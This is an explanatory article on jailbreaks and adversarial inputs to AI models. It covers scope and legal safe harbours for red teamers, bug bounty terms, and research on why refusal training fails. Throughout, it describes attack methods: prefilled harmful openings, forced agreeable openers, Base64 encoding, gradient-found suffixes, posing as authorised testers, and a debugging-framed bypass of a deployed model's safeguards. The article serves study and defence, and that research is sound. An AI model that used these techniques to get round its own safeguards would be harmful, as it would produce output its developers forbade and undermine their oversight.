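# Adversarial inputs that draw harmful outputs from AI models within permitted use

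## What is an adversarial input, and what does staying in scope mean?

An adversarial input is text, an image or audio that someone has crafted so that an AI model produces output its developer trained or configured it not to produce. A jailbreak is an adversarial input that gets a chatbot or other large language model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The word also covers reusable techniques for writing such inputs. The writer needs only an ordinary account or a contract to test the system, and submits the input the same way as any other user. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, therefore classifies jailbreaks as "direct prompting attacks", meaning attacks by the system's primary user through queries alone.

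Suppose a paint shop puts an assistant on its website and forbids it to say the word "purple". A customer asks what red and blue make, and the assistant replies that the result is somewhere between the two. The customer then asks for the English translation of the German word *lila*, and the assistant replies "purple". If the customer asked the second question to get the assistant to say the word, the question was a successful adversarial input, and the customer didn't break into anything to do it.

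### From altered pictures to chatbots

The idea of an adversarial input is older than chatbots. NIST traces it to theoretical work from 1988 and to 2004, when two research teams showed that altered messages could fool the simple classifiers in spam filters. The term "adversarial example" came from research on image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the change to a picture that most increased a network's error, and found changes that a person could hardly see. The same change could also mislead a second network trained on different data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed this to the largely linear way in which networks add up their inputs, and used that explanation to develop a fast method for making more examples.

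In this older setting, the attacker can make only small changes to the input. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a panda picture $x$ and an altered version $\tilde{x}$. The distance $\lVert x-\tilde{x}\rVert$ is small and both pictures look like the same panda, yet the network mislabels the altered one. Even this constrained version of the problem remains unsolved. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) pointed to a large remaining gap between accuracy on clean and altered pictures, on a standard set of small images, more than ten years after the problem was discovered.

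A jailbreak of a language model doesn't have to resemble an original input, so the attacker may write anything at any length. The resulting failure is a passage of prose that somebody has to assess, rather than a wrong label that anyone can check. Red teaming of language models, or testing them by playing the attacker with permission or in good faith, took shape from 2022. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) dates the first attacks through direct prompts to the same year and places attacks on AI agents later.

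The literature then grew very quickly. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract every attack from 932 papers published between 2023 and mid-2026, and counted 2,521 distinct attacks after merging duplicates. One popular method appeared under 29 names. Attacks that aim at forbidden output fell from 92% of the distinct attacks in late 2023 to 74% in the first half of 2026, as interest moved towards hijacking the actions of agents.

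### What the attacker is trying to do

A language model does not look a reply up. Given an input $x$, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), the software draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats. A whole response $y$ made of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$ therefore has the probability

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Because the software draws at random, the same question can get different replies. Refusal training changes these probabilities. Developers show the model examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that refusals become more likely and harmful responses become less likely, though still possible.

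A trained model is usually deployed with a system prompt and a set of classifiers. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that an application's developer places ahead of the user's text; the paint shop's ban on "purple" would probably go there. The classifiers are smaller models that check inputs or outputs and can block them. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains that the software joins the system prompt, the user's words and anything that tools have fetched into one sequence of tokens. Only special markers show who wrote which part, and the model processes all of it by the same mechanism.

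Now take a harmful request $q$, the thing the attacker actually wants. The attacker looks for an input $x$, which may be worded quite differently, that does best at

$$\sup_{x}\ \Pr_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\big[J(q,y)=1\big].$$

Here $J$ is the judge, which can be a person, a program or another model. It returns 1 if the response fulfils the request and 0 if it does not. In the paint shop, $q$ is "say the forbidden word". If the plain question about red and blue produces "purple" once in a thousand tries and the question about *lila* produces it four times in ten, the second question is the better $x$. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives essentially this formula, along with a weaker version in which the attacker only has to find some prompt whose response passes the judge. The weaker version is often the realistic one for someone who wants a single answer. The input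 can also span several messages. *SoK* (2025), a survey of guardrails for language models, separates attacks that use one prompt from those that build up over a conversation.

It matters that the judge is given $q$ and not $x$, because a judge that compared "purple" with the question about *lila* would find only a correct translation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of robustness against jailbreaks, withholds the disguised prompt from the judge because the disguise can change the wording too much for the judge to match the response against the original intent. But *SceneJailEval*, by Jiang, Li and colleagues, defines a judge that evaluates the crafted input together with the response, so two papers that both report "jailbreaks" may have given their judges different inputs.

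The plain request also has to fail, or there is nothing to bypass. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) builds this into its procedure by sending each harmful request first in plain form, the "seed prompt", and then in disguised form, the "attack prompt". It measures how much worse the system behaves on the second. It also distinguishes three terms that people often confuse. The hazard is the kind of harm, the attack is the trick, and the risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. In the paint shop example, the attack works well but the risk is close to zero.

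The attacker's task is harder if a filter screens the input. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which proposes such a filter, expresses the attacker's aim as the probability that both the filter passes the input and the judge accepts the response. These two goals conflict to some extent, because an input that hides its purpose completely may no longer convey to the model what the attacker wants.

### The purple experiment

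In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) used the same forbidden-word rule, counting an output as unsafe if and only if it contains "purple". They wanted to know whether defences kept failing because nobody could say exactly what counted as harmful, or because the training did not enforce even a clear rule. The "purple" rule defines unsafe outputs perfectly, so any failure has to come from enforcement.

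The researchers started with three small open models, which avoided the word "purple" on only 11 to 15% of questions written to invite it. After training against the word, all three avoided it on every test question. The researchers then used the models' weights to search for a string of tokens that, added to the end of a question, would make the reply start with "Purple". With such a string added, the trained models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. Further training on these strings brought avoidance back to 100% against new strings found in the same way, but when the researchers repeated the search on the retrained models, it fell below 9%. For one model, the string had to grow from 20 tokens to 100 and then to 300, so the training did make attacks harder.

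These were small models from 2023 and the attacker could read their weights, so the percentages are weak evidence about the models of 2026. The lesson about definitions is more relevant to them. A program that rejects any output containing "purple" solves the problem as Kim and colleagues set it. But it would let "violet" through, so it would fail a paint shop that wanted to keep the colour secret. Nobody has an equally precise rule for real harms, so an attacker can aim for outputs that the developer meant to prevent but the defence doesn't check for.

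### What the attacker can see

The search in that experiment needed white-box access, which in work on language models means having the weights and being able to compute gradients (how much each small change to the input would shift the output). With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. NIST defines white-box access more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data, and describes a range of grey-box cases between white-box and black-box. Black-box access also varies, since some services return token probabilities or let the user change how random the sampling is.

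Wang and colleagues point out that most of the public has only black-box access, and that a realistic attacker with such access cannot send unlimited queries because the provider may notice and close the account. Researchers still have reasons to craft inputs with white-box access, even though, as the same paper notes, someone who holds the weights can usually train the refusals away in a few steps. A developer who plans to release a model behind an interface wants to know the worst case first, and, according to NIST, inputs found on an open model sometimes work on a closed one. In both cases the attacker reads the weights without changing them, and the result is text that anyone could paste into a chat window.

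### Neighbouring attacks

Hofer and colleagues distinguish "jailbreak" from "prompt injection", terms people often use interchangeably, by who attacks and why. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model's own limits. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in an email or web page, the assistant reads them while doing a task for someone else, and the user is often the victim. If a rival paint shop hid a line on its website telling any visiting assistant to recommend the rival's paint, that would be an injection, even if nobody ever said "purple". The two categories can overlap, because NIST also recognises *direct* prompt injection, where the user's own text overrides the application's instructions. The shop's ban is in the system prompt, so a customer who talked the assistant out of it would have carried out both a jailbreak and a direct prompt injection.

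Fine-tuning can produce the same output, but it changes the model itself. Someone downloads an open model and trains it further until it stops refusing. NIST lists this separately as "fine-tuning circumvention". MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, covers both altered weights and crafted prompts, so a report of a "jailbroken model" may describe either. Account theft is even less like an adversarial input, because a thief who logs in as the shop's web developer and deletes the ban gets past a password without learning anything about how the model responds to unusual inputs.

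### Two senses of scope

"In scope" can mean permitted or relevant to the intended task. Security testers use "scope" in the first sense, for what a client has agreed they may touch. For AI models, a use or test is in scope in this sense if the provider or the system's owner has granted the access and agreed to that kind of use or testing. The terms vary a good deal between providers. In the second sense, a request is in scope if it looks like the use the deployment exists for, such as a question about mixing paint sent to a paint shop's chatbot or a request to debug a program in a coding tool.

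An input can meet both conditions and still draw out something forbidden. The customer who asked about red and blue was allowed to use the assistant and was asking about paint, but the assistant was still forbidden to say "purple". Which outputs are forbidden depends on the product. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that helps novelists, which might reasonably write scenes that a mathematics tutor for children should not.

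With real dual-use requests, whose answers can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, the task alone is a poor guide to whether the request is permitted. Anthropic's July 2026 account of the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5 lists debugging among the benign uses that its classifiers should allow, and debugging malware among the prohibited ones. This ambiguity had helped cause the model's suspension a month earlier. The US government ordered restrictions on Fable 5 three days after its release, when it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the method as essentially a request to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the restrictions ended, added that in one case the model had also written code showing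 how to exploit a flaw. The company had an obvious interest in the milder description, but even in the fuller one the request resembled a programmer's ordinary work. Anthropic responded with a new classifier, which it says also flags more harmless coding and debugging than before.

For the riskier kinds of security work, Anthropic relies on permission, asking "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" A model cannot determine this from the request, because a tester under contract to simulate a break-in types much the same words as a real attacker. Anthropic said in July that it expected to block both until it had better ways of telling them apart.

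## Who has agreed to what when a model is tested?

Suppose the paint shop hires a security tester to find out whether customers can get its assistant to say "purple". The shop rents the model from an AI company, so the test involves two sets of permissions. The AI company (the provider) sets terms that everyone with an account accepts, and the shop (the deployer) decides what people may do to its own website and data. A careful shop would also sign a written agreement with the tester.

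The provider's rules usually come in two documents, a usage policy and terms of service. The usage policy sets out which uses are acceptable, and generally forbids more than the law does (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*). The terms of service make the policy binding, so a user who breaks the policy also breaks the terms, and the provider can close the account or sue.

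The test agreement should name the systems the tester may attack, the techniques they may use and what happens to the data. For the paint shop, it might allow typed messages to a copy of the assistant, rule out the payment system and require the tester to delete all transcripts after a month. Anthropic's public bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, has detailed terms of this kind. Under the May 2026 version, testers register with a special email address and put their handle in every request, which helps the company confirm their reports. They may not attack other people's accounts or trick employees, and they may exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists. If they find someone else's data, they must report it and may not keep it.

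### Why the shop can't waive the provider's terms

The shop and the provider have a contract, and only the provider can release the shop from its obligations. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, offers a standard *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* for companies that want to permit AI research. A company that adopts the statement declares that it is "not able to authorize AI research on third-party AI systems". GitHub likewise tells researchers in its own bounty programme that it can't bind any third party.

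How much this matters depends on what the tester is looking for. A provider is unlikely to forbid the word "purple", so the shop's consent is probably enough for that test. But if the shop also wants to know whether its assistant would explain how to make a poison, the tester has to send requests that the provider's policy may well forbid. The provider could then suspend the shop's account and take the assistant offline.

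The provider's permission may also not cover other companies' use of its model. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) mentions HackerOne's concern about models whose owner runs a bounty while the companies deploying them take no part. A researcher might then have permission to attack the model through their own account, but not through the website of a company that deploys it, such as a paint shop.

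### Lawsuits and suspended accounts

Independent researchers often have no test agreement. Longpre and colleagues examined how OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere treated such researchers in early 2024. They found that most of these companies' terms prohibited jailbreaking, whatever the motive. Some companies had promised not to sue security researchers, but the promises covered traditional flaws such as unauthorised access to accounts. Anthropic and Meta also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. OpenAI extended its promise to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the paper.

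Enforcement was hard to predict. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement actions, and the researchers found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. They knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, so it's hard to judge how common suspensions were. Their informal survey of colleagues also missed anyone the rules had deterred from doing safety research at all.

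The paper proposes two protections. Under a *legal safe harbour*, the company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it also tries not to suspend their accounts, and reinstates any it suspends by mistake. Researchers need the second protection because even if they are safe from a lawsuit, they can't finish an experiment without an account. In one jailbreak study that the U.S. Copyright Office reviewed, the researchers left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of their main experiment partly because repeated failed attempts got their accounts suspended. Midjourney banned Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the safe-harbour paper, after Southen reported that its image generator reproduced copyrighted material. Southen opened two more accounts to finish the project and lost those too.

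A company can't easily exempt researchers from suspension if it doesn't know who they are. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would get its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. Companies that didn't want to share control over access could instead offer a transparent appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found that few companies actively protected outside researchers.

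### Would a safe harbour protect attackers?

Longpre and colleagues say the protection depends on what a person did, which a court or reviewer can examine afterwards, so an attacker could not get it just by claiming to do research. Someone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would lose it, so malicious users would face the same legal risks as before.

This reply works well for lawsuits but less well for decisions about accounts. A provider that sees an attack in progress has to decide right away whether to cut it off. If the model then gives usable instructions for a weapon, a later finding of bad faith can't undo that. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that telling researchers from attackers is the main difficulty with a technical safe harbour. Approving researchers in advance addresses this difficulty better than hearing appeals afterwards, though it excludes people whom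 no approved organisation will vouch for.

Another worry is that protected researchers will publish attacks that still work. The paper proposes that they report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. That custom comes from ordinary software security, where the vendor can often fix the flaw in the meantime. A jailbreak may be harder to fix. In the purple experiment, retraining against one set of strings didn't stop a new search from finding others. Researchers can reduce the danger by publishing less. The Copyright Office found that jailbreak researchers had shortened harmful outputs or printed only a few examples.

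Longpre and colleagues report that researchers who are unsure of the rules sometimes share their findings only with close contacts, which delays disclosure and makes the work harder to reproduce.

### HackerOne's safe harbour

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that other companies can adopt. The adopting company exempts good-faith AI research from its terms of service "on a limited basis". It agrees not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections, and to confirm the researcher's good faith if someone else sues. To qualify, researchers must test for flaws or unintended outcomes, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make the system or its users safer. Researchers who withhold findings until somebody pays may not qualify.

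This is mostly a legal safe harbour. The exemption from the terms removes the usual reason for suspending an account, but the company doesn't promise an appeal or reinstatement. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide to the scheme, advises that companies shouldn't decide alone what counts as good faith, a condition Longpre and colleagues had called the most important. The guide also says that adoption doesn't change which systems are in scope, so a company could display the safe-harbour badge while its bounty programme excludes the model.

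HackerOne named no adopters when it launched the scheme, which companies must opt into. New programmes get its older safe harbour for security research by default. The launch announcement listed Anthropic as a customer, but the fields for both safe harbours are blank in the May 2026 record of Anthropic's public bounty. Anthropic's own policy there still gives the company "final and sole discretion" to decide what counts as good faith.

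### Computer-misuse law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law on computer misuse, covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. It allows private lawsuits as well as prosecutions. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had used a valid login to look up a licence plate in return for money. The Supreme Court ruled that he hadn't exceeded authorised access, because the database was open to him and his improper reason for searching it didn't change that.

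On this reading, someone who jailbreaks a chatbot through their own account has a fairly good defence, because the provider let them send messages, even though they used that access for a forbidden purpose. But the Court left open whether only technical barriers can limit access, or whether contracts and policies can too. The case was also about information stored in a database, and it's less clear how to treat a reply the model generates on request. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban is probably in a weaker position, because the provider has withdrawn its permission.

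The Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover every test of an AI model. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, says the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The department defined such research as work on security flaws, and a chatbot that can be prompted to produce hate speech may not have a security flaw in the usual sense. A company's safe harbour can't fill this gap, since it offers no protection from criminal law. Longpre and colleagues note that deliberately generating some kinds of content, especially images and video, is a crime in some places even when the purpose is red teaming.

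### Copyright law

Researchers also worried about section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. In the 2024 round, several groups asked for an exemption for research into biased, harmful or infringing outputs of generative AI. Opponents called the request premature and so broad that it could cover Blu-ray players.

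The Register recommended against the exemption, largely because the law didn't seem to forbid the research. Under section 1201, a measure controls access if people need to supply something, such as a password, to get in. The U.S. Copyright Office reasoned that refusal training and filters don't work like this, since an almost unlimited variety of prompts get through without any key. A jailbreak also didn't seem to count as bypassing them, because the system processes it like any other prompt. The Office thought this was probably true even of random-looking strings found by an algorithm. It treated opening a new account with valid details similarly, but added that it wasn't approving the practice.

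The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the US government on telecoms policy, agreed with the Register that section 1201 wouldn't reach most of the research, but thought that some prompts might violate it and that fear of the law was already discouraging researchers. The Register replied that nobody had given a concrete example of research abandoned because of section 1201, and that the real obstacle was the companies' control over their platforms, which a copyright exemption wouldn't change. The Librarian accepted the Register's recommendation in October 2024 and, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's final rule, agreed that AI safety research needed wider attention from Congress and regulators.

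Researchers did not get the exemption, but they did get an official opinion that they probably didn't need it. That opinion rests on a record that the Register repeatedly called thin, and a court could disagree. The next round is already under way, with petitions due in August 2026 and renewed exemptions running from October 2027, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. AI researchers have no exemption from 2024 to renew, so they would need a new one.

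### Checking who is a tester

A tester can't prove to a model that they have permission just by saying so, because the claim is only text that anyone could type. Attackers have posed as authorised testers. Even a scanned contract wouldn't help much, because the model can't reliably tell whether the contract is genuine or whether the sender is the person named in it.

Providers check identity outside the conversation and attach permission to test to an account. In Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, for example, researchers apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and open an account with a HackerOne email address. Anthropic gives them free access to a model under a separate name, which reflects the model and classifiers on its most advanced public system. They may use it only for authorised red teaming. OpenAI also vets applicants for its network of outside testers. According to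 CyberScoop, the company chooses what they work on, and some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year.

This shows the provider who has been approved, but not what they intend to do with a particular answer. An approved person can still misuse the account or lend it to someone else. The provider can at least trace the requests to a person who signed an agreement.

### Bounties and disclosure

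Anthropic's two bounty programmes have quite different rules. The public one covers infrastructure and code but excludes jailbreaks, and Anthropic asks researchers to email those to the company instead. Anthropic's promise not to sue covers only research that follows the bounty policy, so it's unclear whether a researcher who emails a jailbreak is protected. In the policy, Anthropic supports a right to publish vulnerabilities but asks researchers to wait for its written confirmation before telling anyone else.

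Anthropic's model safety programme pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, which it defines as a technique that reliably gets forbidden responses whatever the request. The technique has to get detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions that Anthropic shares with participants. The payment depends on how detailed and accurate the answers are, and Anthropic decides whether they qualify. OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March for abuse and safety risks, including those that don't count as security vulnerabilities.

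Participants in Anthropic's programme need its consent to publish a jailbreak, even one the company has already fixed. They also can't reveal the test questions or details of the safeguards. Anthropic can keep, use and publish whatever they submit. These terms prevent working attacks from circulating, but they also let Anthropic decide how much outsiders learn about the failures testers find.

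## Why can a model trained to refuse still be made to comply?

Developers first pretrain a chatbot's model to predict the next token across a wide range of text, then train it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. The model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, including information its developers don't want it to repeat, and refusal training usually leaves that knowledge in place. To explain why refusals fail, researchers have examined the aims of the training, the wording of refusals, the model's internal activity and the mathematics of probability.

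### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two ways in which safety training fails. One, *competing objectives*, arises when the model's training to be safe conflicts with its training to follow instructions or to continue text plausibly. Suppose a customer tells the paint shop's assistant to begin its reply with "What a lovely question about colour!" and then asks for the forbidden word. Training rewards the model for following harmless instructions, so it writes the opening. Pretraining also taught it to favour likely continuations, and a refusal would be an unlikely one after that opening.

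*Mismatched generalisation* occurs when the model has a skill that its safety training didn't cover. For example, the assistant may have learned Morse code in pretraining, but every example that taught it to avoid "purple" was in plain English. It might then answer a question in Morse code that it would refuse in English.

The researchers couldn't inspect how companies had trained their models, so they built attacks from each idea and then changed the part that was supposed to make them work. They used 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming, and labelled the replies by hand. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered one of the 32 when they asked plainly. An attack that dictated an agreeable opening worked on seven requests (22%), compared with two (6%) when the opening was just "Hello!". Another attack banned the usual wording of a refusal and worked on eight (25%), but on none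 when its rules were reversed. With so few requests, the second comparison is firmer because its gap is larger. On Anthropic's Claude v1.3, the agreeable opening never worked.

To test mismatched generalisation, researchers wrote requests in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, and asked for encoded replies. This worked on 34% of requests with GPT-4 but only 3% with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly couldn't read the encoding. Encoding only the request worked 9% of the time with GPT-4, so the form of the reply mattered too.

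Wei and colleagues argued that larger models wouldn't solve either problem. GPT-4's training method rewarded good replies but also penalised the model for drifting from its earlier version, so safety had to compete with other aims whatever the model's size. A larger model also has more skills for safety training to cover. They acknowledged that the evidence for all this is indirect, because an attack inspired by a theory can work for some other reason.

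### Refusals that are only a few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. Suppose the shop's assistant originally had a 50% chance of opening with "The answer is" and, after that opening, a 90% chance of continuing with "purple". Training could cut the chance of the opening to 0.1% without changing the 90%. The full sentence would become very rare, but anything that restored the opening would make "purple" likely again.

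To measure this, the researchers paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers from a jailbroken model. They fed each answer, token by token, to a refusal-trained model and to the base model it came from. At each position $k$ they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{trained}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\big\|\,p_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big),$$

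which is zero when the predictions agree and grows as they differ. For two families of small open models, Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model continued it much as the base model would have.

A refusal opening also made the base models look safe. The base version of Llama 2, which had no refusal training, gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions. That fell to 2.1% when the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model can therefore learn to look safe by changing little more than its opening words, and ordinary training doesn't make it change more than that. People who write example replies don't begin a harmful answer and then break off. When a model instead learns from scores on its own replies, and always opens with a refusal, it is hardly ever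 penalised for how it would have continued a harmful reply.

Qi and colleagues then tried to make the refusals deeper by training Llama 2's chat model further on 256 examples, many of which began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's usefulness, which fell only slightly. The table gives the share of the 330 instructions that drew a harmful response.

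| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplying the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adding a string found with the model's gradients | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Sampling replies under varied randomness settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

An attacker can write the opening tokens of the model's reply only if the interface allows it, as Anthropic's did in 2024. Otherwise, the attacker has to get the model to write them, as in the attack that makes the model begin with an agreeable opening.

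How far into a response a model's refusals extend depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) repeated the token-by-token measurement after training models on examples in a staged order. Between tokens 20 and 100, this training suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method. Evidence also suggests that models recognize harm further into a response than their refusals extend. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signs of harmfulness grew clearer as a harmful response got longer. These signs appeared mainly when the researchers inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn, and only weakly in the response's own tokens.

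### A simple internal feature

A model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. A concept often corresponds to a *direction*, a fixed pattern in these numbers that can be stronger or weaker. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction for refusal in each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion weights. Suppressing it made the models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the poses could be dangerous.

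Arditi and colleagues also tested how an adversarial input affects the refusal direction. They added a machine-found string to 128 harmful requests and ran the requests through a model with 1.8 billion weights. The refusal direction became about as weak as it was for harmless requests, whereas random strings of the same length left it strong. The parts of the model that contributed most to the direction had shifted their attention from the request to the string. The researchers tested only one string on one small model, and they warned that the direction might represent something like "danger" rather than refusal.

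In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The directions for these refusals differed a good deal, but strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model phrased its refusal.

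Recognising harm and refusing also seem to be separate. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes experiments by Zhao and colleagues in which a jailbreak suppressed a model's refusal, but the model could still represent the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverged most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

The closely related Llama 3 8B may offer a parallel. In *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026) attacked it with machine-found strings while taking its answers from different layers. The attacks worked on 4% of 50 requests at layer 15 and 28% at the final layer. But for Llama 2 the figures were 36% and 44%, so the vulnerability doesn't always first appear in the late layers.

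### A theorem about what training leaves behind

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, training that makes a behaviour rare can't stop every prompt from bringing it back. They score each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+.$$

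$P_-$ is the badly behaved source, $P_+$ is the well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad source before anyone enters a prompt. The theorem requires that:

- $\alpha$ is greater than zero.
- $P_-$ has an average score of at most some negative number $\gamma$, whatever the prompt.
- The sources stay distinguishable. However much text $P_-$ has already produced, the log-likelihood ratio of its next sentence favours $P_-$ over $P_+$ by more than some fixed $\beta>0$ on average.

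Then for any small $\epsilon>0$ there is a prompt that pulls the whole model's average score below $\gamma+\epsilon$. The guaranteed length in sentences is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\Big).$$

The proof rests on Bayes' rule. Imagine that the paint shop's assistant is a mixture of a discreet clerk, who never names the colour, and a chatterbox, who always does. The chatterbox starts with a weight of one in a thousand. A customer writes in the chatterbox's style, and each sentence is ten times as likely to come from the chatterbox as from the clerk. Each sentence therefore multiplies the chatterbox's odds by ten, from 1:999 to 10:999 and so on. Its share rises from 0.1% to 1%, 9%, 50%, 91% and, after five sentences, 99%. If more training had cut the starting weight to one in a million, the customer would need only three more sentences to reach 99%.

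Wolf and colleagues describe the result as covering any behaviour with a non-zero probability, but it requires stronger assumptions. A model that occasionally produces a bad sentence may not contain a source that stays bad under every prompt. If the two sources begin to produce similar sentences as the text gets longer, the odds may stop changing. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, not a complete set of instructions.

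Researchers used a chat version of Llama 2 to test the idea that a model is a mixture of a well-behaved source and a badly behaved one, and that a prompt can shift the weight towards the second. Nobody can extract the two sources from a real model, so they trained a copy to be disagreeable and used its text as the prompt. About three sentences were enough to make the original model disagreeable too. They estimated that the badly behaved source started with a weight between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion, depending on the behaviour. The experiments covered behaviours such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, so they don't show how easily a prompt could draw out dangerous technical knowledge.

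The theorem applies to a model with fixed weights whose reply reaches the user. With an external classifier, the attacker needs a harmful reply that also gets through:

$$\Pr(\text{harm delivered}\mid s)=\Pr(\text{harmful reply}\mid s)\times\Pr(\text{passes}\mid s,\ \text{harmful reply}).$$

Under the theorem, a prompt can bring the first factor on the right close to its maximum, but the theorem puts no lower limit on the second. A classifier might even easily spot a prompt full of the bad source's typical text. The provider can also close the account. Choosing the best of $n$ replies from the same model gives much less protection, because the prompt has shifted all of them. This adds only $\log n/\beta$ sentences to the prompt length that the theorem guarantees is sufficient.

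### Refusing and being unable

In October 2026, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, measured how much probability can remain on harmful replies when a model appears to refuse. For a prompt $x$, they define *harmful reachability* as the total probability of all continuations of $L$ tokens that a judge labels harmful:

$$H_L(x)=\sum_{y_{1:L}:\,J(x,y_{1:L})=1}p(y_{1:L}\mid x).$$

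There are far too many continuations to check them all, so the researchers kept at most the two most likely tokens at each step and stopped after eight tokens, which leaves no more than 256 continuations. They used another language model to classify each one, then added up the probabilities of those it labeled harmful.

In one test, four small open models refused all 100 harmful requests when the software always chose the most likely next token. When replies were drawn at random instead, the probability of a harmful one was 0.211 for Mistral 7B, or about one in five, compared with 0.004 for two Qwen models and 0.002 for Llama 3.1 8B. A test that checked only the single most-likely-token reply to each request would have rated all four models the same.

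Eight tokens cover only the start of an answer, so this mostly measures whether the model begins to comply. The researchers combined 30 of the requests with 18 known jailbreak templates and sampled 100 replies to each combination. Prompts with higher reachability still generally produced more harmful replies, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73 depending on the model.

Reachability is measured for one prompt at a time, so a low value doesn't show that a model can't produce the text. Llama had almost no harmful probability on the plain requests, but at least one template worked on 77% of the requests tested with templates. The Qwen models looked much safer than Mistral on plain requests but had higher harmful probability under the templates.

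### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations could be true at once, though they lead to different predictions. For example, a gap in the training data could weaken the internal refusal signal, and the reply would then open by complying instead of refusing.

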